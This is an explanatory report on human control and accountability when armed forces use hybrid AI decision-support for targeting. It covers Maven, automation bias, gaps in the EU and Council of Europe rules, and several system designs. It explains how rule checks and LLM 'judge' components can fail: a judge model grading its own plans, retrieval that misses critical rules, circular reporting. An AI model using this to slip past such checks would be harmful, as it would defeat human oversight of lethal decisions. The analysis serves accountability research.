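# Human control and accountability when armed forces use hybrid AI decision support

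## What are hybrid decision-support systems, and what do control and accountability mean here?

Armed forces use decision-support systems to find targets, plan routes and compare courses of action. A decision-support system is software that gives information or a recommendation to a person, who makes the decision. A hybrid system combines parts that learned their behaviour from data with parts that apply facts and rules people wrote. Armed forces keep the design of most fielded systems secret, so much of what outsiders know comes from demonstrations, company statements and journalism.

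An officer at a headquarters might see a map on which the software has drawn a box around a vehicle beside a warehouse and labelled it a rocket launcher, with a confidence score of 91 per cent. Below the label is a list of checks, all marked green. The location is not on the no-strike list, the register of schools, hospitals and other places that the force must not attack. The estimated civilian harm is under the commander's limit, and current orders allow attacks on this type of target. The officer can approve the target, reject it or ask for another look.

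The scene is invented, but most of its pieces exist. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the US military's main AI targeting platform, built by Palantir. Computer-vision models label possible targets in live drone or satellite video, and each appears in a yellow box. The user picks a target, compares aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, and can order the strike from the same screen. The models also attach confidence scores to their detections, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*.

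The list of green checks is the least documented part. Defense One (2026) explains that no-strike lists are a normal part of US targeting, but the CSIS account mentions no automatic check against them or against a force's orders on when to fire, so calling Maven hybrid in the strict sense is an inference. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, has the officer test each recommendation against the orders in force, using a justification traceable to its data sources. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), by the German sensor maker HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a mock-up in which a chat assistant helps to identify an eligible target while "implicitly considering" such orders. The word "implicitly" matters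 because a tendency inside a language model is not a rule that staff can read and change.

### Learned and symbolic components

A learned component is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data, such as an image classifier that estimates whether a person is carrying a weapon. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues use this example to explain training in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*. The program is given labelled pictures of people with and without weapons, and it adjusts numbers called weights until its answers match the labels more often, without anyone writing down what a rifle looks like. A symbolic component applies facts and rules that people have written down, such as an instruction to reject any target within 500 metres of a listed hospital.

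Military decision support began with written rules. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes traditional systems as reasoning from doctrine and expert knowledge that their builders had spelled out. These systems were brittle. Schraagen, in *Introduction to Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, cites a 1987 study of a fault-diagnosis program whose users had to interpret vague instructions, guess the program's goal and correct it when it went wrong. Deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of weights, removed much of the need to write knowledge out by hand. But no person can follow a calculation with tens of millions of parameters, and a small change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it.

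Engineers combine the two because each is strong where the other is weak. Networks find patterns in pictures and signals, while rules carry knowledge that people can inspect. When the learned part is a neural network, the usual name for the combination is neuro-symbolic AI, and Hagos and Rawat (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic AI for Military Applications*, write its general form as

*y* = *g*( *f*( Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ + *b* ), *z* )

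Here the *x*ⱼ are inputs, such as pixel values, and the weights *w*ⱼ and the constant *b* come from training. The function *f* turns the sum of the weighted inputs and *b* into the network's output, *z* is a written rule or fact, and *g* combines the two into the final result *y*. Hagos and Rawat note that *g* can take very different forms. If *g* allows the hospital rule to block a target, whoever wrote the rule has real power over the recommendation. But if the rule only lowers the score a little, a high score from the network can still outweigh it, even though the system is still hybrid.

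### Where software advises in the targeting cycle

The targeting cycle is the routine by which a force chooses, attacks and reviews targets. Doctrines divide it differently. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, condense several of them into four phases. Six plain steps show more clearly where the software comes in:

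1. A commander sets the aim and asks for options. Software advises little here, apart from wargames that may colour the commander's thinking.
2. Intelligence staff build a list of possible targets and a no-strike list. Software advises heavily: it flags objects in imagery, and it can nominate a person whose daily movements resemble those of existing suspects.
3. A specialist, the "weaponeer", matches targets with munitions. Software can rank the available weapons and may help to estimate the harm to civilians.
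4. An officer with the authority to do so judges whether the attack would be lawful and worthwhile, then approves or refuses it. The software's recommendation is on the screen, but the judgement belongs to the officer.
5. Forces locate the target again, track it and attack. Software can send an alert when the target reaches a given place, or show which weapon is free.
6. Analysts assess the result, and software helps to estimate the damage.

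The steps overlap and repeat, and the fifth can happen very quickly. The advisory commission for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a planned European successor to fighters such as the Eurofighter, divides that step into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021) places the check on rules of engagement inside this real-time sequence, when there is the least time to think.

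Only the fourth step looks like "the decision", but software has already worked on the second and third. An essay in E-International Relations (2022) argues that military decisions result from a process rather than a single moment, so any program used in that process affects the decision. The officer with the green checks chooses among targets that the software found. If the software missed a better target, or left out the picture that showed children near the warehouse, the approval screen would not show the omission.

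### What the officer has to judge

International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, puts three duties on anyone who plans or decides on an attack. Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution means taking feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians, such as checking the target again, using a smaller weapon or attacking at a different hour. Rules of engagement are a military's own orders on when and how its members may use force. They can be stricter than the law but cannot permit what it forbids.

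A correct label is not enough to make a decision to fire lawful, as an Australian experiment illustrates. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had officer cadets play a gunner covering a patrol. The cadets' orders allowed them to fire only on positive identification of hostile intent, and the briefing warned that civilians in the area carried weapons. An accurate "rifle" label therefore might not settle whether to shoot.

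*Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) reports that Neil Davison, an adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), made this point more generally at a 2023 panel. In his view, nobody can code a legal judgement into a system, and software supplies only a "technical proxy" that supports one. The second green check is such a proxy. It compares an estimate with a limit that someone fixed beforehand, whereas proportionality depends on the military advantage and civilian harm expected from this particular attack at this hour.

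### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. It need not contain any AI. Blanchard and Bruun point out that some classifications include landmines, and Schraagen gives the example of the Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range and fires automatically on conventional programming. The SIPRI comparison finds these main differences:

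| | Decision-support system | Autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Place in the targeting cycle | Most steps | The attack itself |
| Role | Informs a person's decision | Carries out a decision that people made in general terms beforehand |
| Path from error to harm | A person must believe the output and act on it | A false identification can lead straight to an attack |
| Main legal worry | People lean too heavily on the output when they apply the law | A judgement made before activation may no longer hold when the weapon fires |

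The table describes roles, and the same equipment can move between them. The US Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system fires by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that the category depends on configuration, orders and command arrangements as much as on the machine. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law who spoke on the same panel as Davison, instead placed a system on the decision-making side if it has the capacity to connect its data processing to the use of force, whether or not a human is involved. Under her test, the Patriot stays in the same category in both modes.

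The disagreement matters in practice because firms are now building the connection. Rozouvan (2026) reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Palantir representatives described a case in which the platform behind Maven sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot had only to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. That arrangement arguably already crosses the line under Klonowska's test. For Blanchard and Bruun, whether it does would depend on what the pilot could still judge.

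Blanchard and Bruun argue that a decision-support system becomes a "de facto" autonomous weapon if operators approve whatever it recommends. This can happen even when the system is not connected to a weapon. Causes include automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the pace of the work. The journalist Katrina Manson, in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), describes an army targeter who began as a sceptic but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little insight into why the software had flagged each target. She also reports that Maven's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000 once it included large language models. That is about one every seventeen seconds around the clock, although the time available for each depends on how many people share the work.

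CSIS takes a more favourable view and argues that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. It cites exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq-war cell of more than two thousand. This is strong evidence of efficiency, but it does not measure how many false labels the 20 people caught. Manson's targeter is a single case, so we need experiments and incident records to establish how often approval becomes a reflex.

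### Control, and three ways of answering for a decision

People commonly describe control by where the human stands in relation to a loop of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person approves each action. For example, in *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator*, Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues (2023) built a simulation in which a drone operator confirms or rejects each air-defence vehicle that the software detects, or marks it for further investigation. With a human on the loop, the system acts while a person supervises and can intervene. A human before the loop sets limits in advance, such as the permitted target types, area and duration.

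A hybrid system usually involves more than one of these positions. The officer who clicks "approve" is in the loop, while the lawyer, planner or programmer who wrote the rule about hospitals, perhaps months earlier, is before the loop and may never see the target. Knowing that there was "a human in the loop" is therefore little help in working out who controlled what. Meaningful human control requires more: people must have enough understanding, time and power over a system to decide its effects and answer for them. How much is enough is disputed. The US Department of Defense avoids the term "meaningful human control" and, Schraagen reports, prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment".

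Suppose the rocket launcher was actually a well-drilling rig, and the strike killed its crew. Moral responsibility concerns whether the officer deserves blame, which depends on what the officer knew and had the means and time to check. Accountability is the obligation to explain the decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, such as a superior, an investigator or a court. Liability is a legal duty to bear punishment or pay compensation. Those who may be liable include the officer, the commander and the state.

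The duty to explain an action, the blame for it and the liability for its harm can fall on different parties. An officer may have to account for every click and leave the inquiry without blame, while the state still owes money to the families. A commander who allowed ten seconds per target may deserve more blame than the person who clicked. Ethics guidelines often blur these terms. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB summarise a survey of guidelines in which "responsibility" also covers accountability, liability and acting with integrity. A force could therefore publish a principle of responsibility and keep excellent logs without settling who would face a penalty.

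Blanchard and Bruun report wide agreement that responsibility for legal determinations stays with humans and cannot pass to a machine. The difficulty is identifying which humans are responsible. Nobody may be able to reconstruct why the classifier mistook a drilling rig for a launcher, and many people's choices may have shaped the recommendation, from those who labelled the training pictures to those who set the harm limit. If the system contributed to a wrongful death and no person can fairly be held responsible, there is a responsibility gap. Operators may even welcome some of that vagueness. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", a tendency to defer to a machine because shared responsibility hurts less when things go wrong.

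A commander can read an explicit rule, a lawyer can object to it, and a log can record that it was applied and by whose authority. But a rule can give the wrong result when the facts supplied to it are wrong or incomplete. The line "permitted target type" turned green because a classifier had mislabelled the drilling rig as a launcher, and the no-strike check passes for any hospital that nobody entered on the list. Three green lines may also make the officer less inclined to look at the picture again. The central question is whether adding explicit rules to a learned system makes it easier for people to control and answer for, or only makes it seem so. That depends on whether someone with the power to stop the strike on the rig could have seen, in the time available, that the rules were relying on a false label.

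## How does accountability for military AI differ from AI ethics in civilian life?

Many government rules for AI concern civilian decisions. Two European examples are the European Union's AI Act of 2024 and a treaty on AI and human rights from the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. Like a targeting aid, much of the software they cover advises a person, who then decides. For example, a bank's program scores a loan application and a loan officer signs the refusal, or a hospital's program marks a shadow on a scan and a doctor makes the diagnosis. In its explanatory report on the treaty, the Council of Europe (2024) names lending and recruitment among the uses that could lead to human-rights violations.

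Suppose a bank's program wrongly marks an applicant as a bad risk. She knows that the bank refused her. Article 14 of the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024) asks states to ensure that people like her can complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision "made or substantially informed by" the system. The word "informed" means this applies even if a human took the final decision. The crew of a drilling rig that a military classifier mislabelled as a rocket launcher would have no such rights under the draft convention, partly for legal reasons and partly because of what armed forces do.

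### Lawful harm and the people who suffer it

Nobody designs a lending or diagnostic program to harm people, so a death or serious injury is a reason to suspect a fault. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces, rests on that assumption. It covers any incident or malfunction that leads, even indirectly, to a person's death or to serious damage to property.

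A targeting aid can work perfectly and still lead to the harms covered by the EU definition of a reportable incident. The law of war permits deliberate attacks on fighters, and it tolerates some expected civilian deaths within the limits of proportionality. A force that adopted the EU definition word for word might therefore have to report most of its successful strikes. Investigators could not tell from those reports alone which strikes broke the law, because they would also need to know what the commander expected when approving each attack. Most of that evidence is in the force's own records and the memory of its staff.

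The people at risk also have less chance to challenge a decision made with the software's help. A patient can question the doctor and often has time for a second opinion. The rig's crew had not asked for any decision and had no contact with the headquarters where an officer was looking at their vehicle. They could not appeal before the strike, and a later appeal could not help anyone it killed. Neither European text obliges a force to tell survivors that software helped to choose the target, and survivors who don't know that have little reason to ask for the logs.

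Civilian uses of AI have similar failings. A job applicant rejected by an AI filter may never learn that no recruiter read the application, but she can usually turn to a court or regulator in her own country. The families of a crew killed by a military force may live in a state that has no authority over that force.

### How bias and explanation change meaning

In civilian life, bias usually means that members of some group are refused more often, or get worse terms, without good reason. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, gives the example of risk-scoring tools for permits and licences that in effect exclude certain groups from public services.

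In targeting, the same kind of flaw can mark members of a group as people a force may kill. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI*, describe a program that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers use them widely. Another program might classify any group of armed men, including a hunting party, as a target. The danger is greatest when fighters wear no uniform, because the program must then rely on assumptions about how an enemy behaves.

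Software can also overlook people. A program trained on few pictures of wheelchairs may not detect wheelchair users. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* adds the example of a system that uses phone activity as a proxy for civilian presence, so that a district with few phones looks empty. The estimate of civilian harm would omit those residents and stay under the commander's limit, so the officer would see a green line. These examples are hypothetical. SIPRI drew on published literature, five interviews and a workshop with 15 experts, which can identify how harm might arise but not how often it does.

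Civilian remedies for bias do not fully work in military targeting. A bank can compare error rates across ethnic groups and try to close the gap. In targeting, equal error rates would not be enough, because a program that mistook civilians of every group for fighters equally often would endanger all of them. The law of war also requires a force to treat fighters and civilians differently, and lawyers disagree about whether its separate ban on discrimination by race, religion or sex applies to the choice of targets. Better data would help, but Bruun and Bo warn that fitting data to a particular place requires more information about the people who live there, and so more surveillance of them. The July amendment lets companies process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias only under strict safeguards, which do not bind an army that collects data solely to improve a targeting system.

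Military AI also has to be explained to different people. The convention's drafters had the affected person in mind. In his introduction to *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* (2024), which he edited, Schraagen instead wants developers and certifying authorities, and in some cases users and regulators, to be able to scrutinise a system. He also wants data and decisions to be traceable so that a force can respond to an inquiry.

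An applicant refused by a civilian AI system needs to know which entry in her file to correct. A commander considering a strike, perhaps with seconds left, needs to know why the classifier labelled an object a launcher and how often it confuses launchers with other machinery. Months later, an investigator needs the image, the software version, the rule settings and the name of whoever approved the strike. The families of people harmed in the strike would see this material only if the force or a court released it. The force has reason to be reluctant, because revealing which features the classifier uses would help an enemy avoid detection.

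Hagos and Rawat expect hybrid methods to benefit health care and finance as well as defence, and the technique may well transfer. But a readable rule helps only people who have access to it, and in military use the people on the ground do not.

### Secrecy, deception, scarce data and rank

Armed forces keep their targeting software and its test results secret, so outsiders cannot test it the way they can test a lender. A journalist can check a lender for bias by submitting two applications that differ only in the surname.

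An enemy army has far greater means of deception than a loan applicant who lies to a bank about their income, and the law of war allows it to use camouflage and decoys. A good score in last year's tests is therefore weak evidence of how a program will perform against an opponent who has since learned what the program detects. Deception also complicates blame, because after a wrongful strike investigators must work out whether the program was poor, the trick was unusually good, or the staff should have expected the deception.

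Scarce data make such errors harder to prevent. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* notes that armed forces may have less data than an online retailer because the law restricts what they can gather, yet need more because the situations are complex. They also get poorer feedback than a bank, which finds out whether its borrowers repaid, because they may never establish who was in a vehicle they hit. If analysts record the strike as a success, the error can enter the next set of training data as a correct answer. Older data also lose value because, as SIPRI notes, a long conflict can increase the number of people with disabilities and change how civilians move about.

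A military chain of command spreads a decision over many people. A bank also divides its work among a software supplier, a risk department and a loan officer, but a loan applicant can complain to the bank. In an armed force, one person sets the limit on harm, another approves the list of targets and a third gives an officer ten seconds for each target. The officer may face punishment for disobeying a lawful order to work at that pace. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that legal and moral responsibility may no longer coincide when AI takes part in value judgements.

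A military chain of command can also make accountability easier, because it gives each officer an identifiable superior with a duty to supervise, which many companies lack. Immunities and contractors' legal defences may still block claims by victims' families.

### What the European rules leave out

Article 2(3) of the AI Act, in the July 2026 text that Eduverse reproduces, excludes AI systems to the extent that they are sold, deployed or used "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion holds "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it applies to private contractors as well as armies.

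The European Union's *Recital 24*, part of the Act's preamble, explains the choice. Member states keep sole responsibility for national security, and defence policy is subject to public international law, which the recital calls "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force. The recital also deals with products that cross the line:

- If a company sells one system for both military and civilian purposes, the system falls under the Act and the company must comply, although the army's own use stays outside.
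- If police take over a military system, even temporarily, the Act applies and the police must see to compliance.
- If an army takes a civilian image classifier and uses it to find targets, the Act does not govern that use.

These rules could matter a good deal because, according to Zampaglione and colleagues, armed forces increasingly rely on technology that civilians already use. Some targeting software may therefore have a civilian version whose documentation regulators can demand. The boundary will cause disputes, however. Verfassungsblog notes that national security, which the Act leaves out, is difficult to separate from public security, which it covers.

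The Council of Europe treaty has a shorter exclusion in Article 3(4): "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." According to the Council of Europe's explanatory report, the drafters took this language from the organisation's own statute, which keeps defence out of its remit. Article 3(2) separately releases states from applying the treaty to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law, including human rights. The defence clause has no such condition, but the explanatory report says that international law still covers AI in national defence.

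The treaty has had little effect so far, even on civilian uses. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them by members of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports 21 signatures and describes the EU, which ratified in May 2026, as the first party. The Dutch government's treaty database lists no other ratification (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). Israel, Ukraine, the United Kingdom and the United States have signed, but because of Article 3(4) none of them would have to change a targeting system if they ratified. SecurityWeek quotes the civil-society lawyer Francesca Fanucci, who finds the treaty's principles "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that she doubts anyone can enforce them.

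Despite the exclusions, armed forces are still bound by the law of war, human-rights treaties where these apply, the criminal and military law of their own states, and the rules on when a state must answer for a wrongful act. Some of this law may apply to software design. No rule of the law of war mentions bias, but Bruun and Bo argue that the duty to take constant care to spare civilians may oblige a force to look for bias and reduce it. On their reading, a force that never checked whether its program could detect wheelchairs might already be in breach.

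The exclusions mostly remove procedure. Outside the military, the AI Act provides for regulators who supervise the market and, for some systems, an assessment by an independent body before sale. The law of war imposes strict duties on whoever plans or decides on an attack, but it doesn't provide a regulator that the rig's crew can contact.

### Would stricter use of general principles be enough?

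Some engineers think that military AI does not need its own ethics. Guillaume Gadek of Airbus Defence and Space, in a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, applies ALTAI, an EU-supported checklist for trustworthy AI, to three military cases. He finds shortcomings in the checklist but concludes that such assessments add value. He also argues that explainable AI and exhaustive testing, though desirable, are neither sufficient nor necessary for a decision to use a system. Gadek's employer makes military equipment, but existing guidelines also support the view that military AI needs no separate ethics. Schraagen cites a survey of 84 sets of AI principles in which transparency, fairness, avoidance of harm, responsibility and privacy came up most often. NATO's 2021 principles address much the same concerns, including bias mitigation, explainability and traceability.

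Applying civilian AI ethics more strictly is a good way to handle several of the differences. Because an enemy may try to deceive the system, it needs harder tests, with people paid to fool it. Scarce or ageing data call for wider margins of error and regular checks in the field. Banks and hospitals do versions of both, and armed forces could do more without any new principle. Secrecy is harder to deal with, but a state can give inspectors security clearance.

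The principle of avoiding harm, if applied strictly enough, would forbid a targeting aid. A force that wants to keep the system must state which harms it accepts, and it cannot get that answer from a general checklist. The answer depends partly on the law of war and partly on the commander's judgement of the particular attack.

A civilian AI ethics checklist can ask whether the people affected by an output are able to challenge it. The crew of the rig cannot, so someone else would have to do it for them before the strike, such as a legal adviser who can see the original image and has the authority to delay the attack. A force that marks the question "not applicable" can complete the checklist without appointing anyone to this role.

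## How does a hybrid system reach a recommendation, and where can it go wrong?

A legal adviser who wants to delay a strike has to know which part of the software to doubt. In the invented case of the drilling rig, the label "rocket launcher" came from a classifier trained on pictures, while the green lines below it came from rules and lists that people had written. The adviser would need another image to test the label, and the wording and date of each list to test the green lines. The formula from Hagos and Rawat, written more compactly, keeps the two apart:

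*y* = *g*( *f*( *Wx* + *b* ), *z* )

In the rig example, the network's output *f*(*Wx* + *b*) is "launcher, 0.91", *z* is the no-strike list, and *g* combines them into the result *y* on the screen. *z* is a given in the formula, which has no term for who wrote the list or when.

Systems differ most in *g*. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) catalogues thirteen ways to couple a language model with rules, but four broader designs are enough to explain the military examples.

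### A detector that feeds written rules

In this design the network does the looking and the rules draw the conclusion:

1. A network labels the objects in an image and gives each label a score.
2. Software turns the labels into statements that a rule can use, such as "object 12 is a launcher".
3. Rules combine these statements with stored facts. One rule might nominate any launcher that lies outside every protected zone.
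4. The screen shows the conclusion, sometimes with the statements and rules behind it.

One current example, *NEUROSYMLAND* (2026), assesses landing sites for drones. A neural network divides the camera image into regions, and software uses them to build a graph of facts about the scene. Rules written in Scallop, a probabilistic logic programming language, then produce hazard and safety scores. Before the flight, OpenAI's o3 model drafts rules using constraints that experts specify and failures from earlier tests. The experts keep control of the final logic, and no language model runs during the flight. Every score comes with a record of the facts and rules that contributed to it.

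This refinement changes only the rules and leaves the network that divides the image fixed. If the network labelled a pond as a lawn, no improvement to the rule about lawns would keep the drone out of the water.

The Dutch research organisation TNO has worked on a tighter combination. Hagos and Rawat describe its neuro-symbolic modelling for operational decisions as a system that generates and evaluates courses of action in a simulated battlespace. Elsewhere in their survey, they describe the work more modestly as an argument for automating the understanding of a situation from diverse sources. In the follow-up study, *Using Relational Concept Networks*, De Heer, Voogd and colleagues (2019) built a network that learns relations between named concepts from data. They tested it with expert rules on a dataset of vehicle attributes and found it a viable alternative to an ordinary network when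 data were scarce or incomplete. The result is useful because armed forces often have such data, but reasoning about vehicle attributes is a much narrower task than comparing plans of attack.

### Rules that veto a learned output

A hybrid system can also apply rules after the learned component has made its proposal. The rules accept the proposal, reject it with a reason, or narrow it, a pattern Handschuh and colleagues call "Model Proposes, Rules Dispose." A no-strike list is the simplest case. Software compares the coordinates of each proposed target with the list and removes any target that matches.

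A veto can only block what the detector passes to it, so it cannot recover anything the detector missed. Handschuh and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier research that a rule placed around a model covers only the failures that the rule's writers foresaw.

Strict rules can make results worse. In one test, a small open model extracted facts from documents correctly 60 per cent of the time on its own. The figure fell to 45 per cent when a rule accepted only statements backed by a verbatim quotation, because the model quoted badly and the rule rejected correct values. A targeting system could lose good evidence in the same way if a rule required it in a form that the sensor could not supply.

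### What a list and a second source add: an invented example

Suppose a drone surveys 1,000 objects, of which 20 are military objectives. The figures in this example are invented. The detector correctly flags 90 per cent of the objectives, or 18. It also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980 objects, or 49. Only 18 of the 67 flags, or 27 per cent, are correct. Most are wrong because the 5 per cent error rate applies to a group 49 times as large as the group of real objectives.

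The next step adds a no-strike list, which we assume never removes a real objective. A good list that removes 60 per cent of the false flags raises the share of correct flags to 48 per cent. An out-of-date list that removes only 30 per cent raises it to 34 per cent.

A second source, such as radio intercepts, can help more. Suppose it confirms 80 per cent of the true flags and 10 per cent of the false ones, and its errors are independent of the detector's. With the good list in place, 88 per cent of the remaining flags are correct, but the check also removes between three and four real objectives.

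| Checks applied | True flags left | False flags left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| Outdated no-strike list | 18 | 34.3 | 34% |
| Good no-strike list | 18 | 19.6 | 48% |
| Good list, second source always repeats the first | 18 | 19.6 | 48% |
| Good list, second source repeats the first half the time | 16.2 | 10.8 | 60% |
| Good list, independent second source | 14.4 | 2.0 | 88% |

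The decimals are averages over many such surveys. If the second source repeats the first, it confirms every flag, and the share of correct flags stays at 48 per cent even though the software has applied every rule correctly. The officer would see about 38 targets, all clear of the no-strike list and backed by two sources, but about 20 would be wrong.

Such repetition can happen without bad faith. An analyst in another unit may write a report based on the detector's alert, and headquarters may then treat that report as a human source. Intelligence staff call this circular reporting. A report by NATO's chief scientist finds that several sources give better awareness than one, but that current processes do not detect circular reporting automatically. A rule requiring two sources is therefore useful only if staff trace each report to its origin instead of just counting reports.

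### A language model with retrieved rules and a judge

The third design uses a language model to plan and gives it written rules to read. Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, tested a system of this kind, PA-LLM-RAG, on a simulated military checkpoint with four gates. Drones, ground vehicles and robots guard the checkpoint, and the system directs them as follows:

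1. A user or a sensor sends a request in ordinary language, such as a report that an unknown vehicle is approaching the west gate.
2. A retriever compares the wording of the request with 30 written rules and picks the three closest matches.
3. A program puts the request, the three rules and the current state of the devices into one prompt.
4. The language model returns a plan in a fixed format that pairs each device with a command.
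5. A component called JudgeLLM compares the plan with the rules and passes or fails it.
6. The program sends the approved commands to the devices. The judge then uses their reported positions to check whether the action took place.

The system goes beyond decision support because the devices act on the plan without anyone approving it first. A force could easily have an officer approve the plan between the fifth and sixth steps, and the officer would then rely on the judge's verdict as they would on any other green line.

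Solanki and colleagues wrote ten commands of rising difficulty and gave them to four open models, for 40 runs in total. The easiest command was to hold all positions, and harder ones involved vehicles at two gates at once or an order that broke a rule. "Hybrid success" is the judge's verdict, while "strict success" requires every prescribed action and full compliance with the rules. Gemma-2B, the smallest model, scored 100 per cent on both measures and took 4.17 seconds on average. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 80 per cent on the hybrid measure and 70 per cent on the strict one. The breakdown by scenario type implies that the judge passed nine of Mistral-7B's ten runs and only two of Qwen-2.5-7B's.

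Solanki and colleagues conclude that the framework detects commands that violate policy, but the evidence is thin. The percentages are consistent with a policy category containing only one command, in which case a score of 100 per cent means one successful run. The same language model also serves as planner and judge, with a different prompt for each role. Gemma and Qwen each scored their own plans, so the gap between their scores could come from better planning or more lenient judging.

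The strict score could help to distinguish between these explanations, but the paper does not specify whether a person, a script or the judge assigned it. It is also unclear how Gemma could succeed in every run on both measures but score only 0.95 on F1, which measures agreement with the correct answers and has a maximum of 1.

Handschuh and colleagues cite two studies that give more reason for caution. In one, a strong model that compared pairs of answers reached the same verdict only about two thirds of the time when the answers swapped places. In the other, models that corrected their own work without outside feedback became less accurate. Neither study concerned checkpoints, but both suggest that a judge should differ from the planner in more than its prompt.

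How much of the checking is symbolic? The rules look symbolic, since each has a number, a priority and a readable sentence. But the retriever treats them as strings of text. It combines fuzzy matching, which measures how closely two strings resemble each other, with Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of different words in both:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

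One test command, "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", has eight words. The rule that every gate must have at least one asset at all times has eleven different words and shares three of them with the command ("all", "to" and "gate"). It therefore scores 3/16, or 0.19, because the two texts contain 16 different words in total. A rule about replacing assets with low batteries scores 2/15, or 0.13, slightly more than the rule against redeploying all assets without a confirmed threat, which scores 2/17, or 0.12. The rule that an operator's instructions cannot override safety scores zero because it shares no word with the command, although its priority is "critical". Fuzzy matching might change this order, but it also compares wording, and the published method does not use a rule's priority in the ranking. The 27 rules that rank too low to be retrieved do not enter the planner's prompt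 as retrieved policy.

The paper's simplified sample prompt also contains a standing instruction to keep the gates covered, so a model could refuse to send everything to the east gate without retrieving any rule.

Only a few parts of PA-LLM-RAG clearly follow a fixed procedure: the output format, the list of permitted device names and commands, and the queue that holds back a less urgent event. They can stop a malformed command but not a harmful one in the correct format. A real symbolic check of the gate rule would take a few lines of code, which would count the devices left at each gate after the plan and refuse the plan if any gate had none. Other rules are harder to check, such as the one that limits devices to observation if someone suspects that noncombatants are present, because counting devices cannot establish whether anyone has that suspicion.

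Handschuh and colleagues compared a model that applies rules from its prompt with a hybrid, in which the model passes facts to a program that applies the rules. They used invented intake interviews of 4 to 96 questions. The hybrid decided all 770 runs correctly. The model working alone did almost as well up to 48 questions, but it got 39 of 60 right at 64 questions and 31 of 60 at 96. At those two lengths, 45 of its 50 errors were unsafe. The researchers used their own rule engine and synthetic cases, so the point at which the hybrid does better may be different in military work. A checkpoint with 30 rules might fall below that point, while the full orders for a campaign might exceed it.

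### A planner that searches for the best option

A planner generates possible moves, simulates the enemy's replies and scores each outcome against an explicit objective. It then recommends the move with the best score. People write the objective, so a lawyer can read it, but the weights in it determine how much of one goal the planner will sacrifice for another.

Suppose the planner's formula awards 3 points for every minute a route saves and deducts 20 for every expected civilian casualty. Route A saves ten minutes and has one expected casualty, so it scores 30 − 20 = 10. Route B saves two minutes, has no expected casualties and scores 6. The planner recommends A. If the deduction rises to 30, A scores 0 and the planner recommends B. A hard limit of zero expected casualties would rule out A however much time it saved. Whether any weight could express the legal test of proportionality is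 a separate dispute.

The US defence research agency DARPA was funding planning software long before language models. Its RAID programme (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) ran from 2004 to 2008, according to *Kinetic and Cyber* (2015). RAID predicted what irregular fighters in a city would do next and suggested how a commander should respond. One part used a network of linked probabilities to estimate the fighters' goals and emotions from their behaviour. Another searched through moves and countermoves, and a third looked for deception. Hagos and Rawat list RAID as neuro-symbolic AI, but *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes methods that are mostly game theory, search and probability, with some automated learning, so "hybrid" is the safer word.

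Ownby and Kott tested RAID in 2005 in simulated battles of about two hours, with live players on both sides. The same commander fought each scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experienced people. The players on the enemy side did not know whether they were facing RAID or the staff. The commander scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, the average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff.

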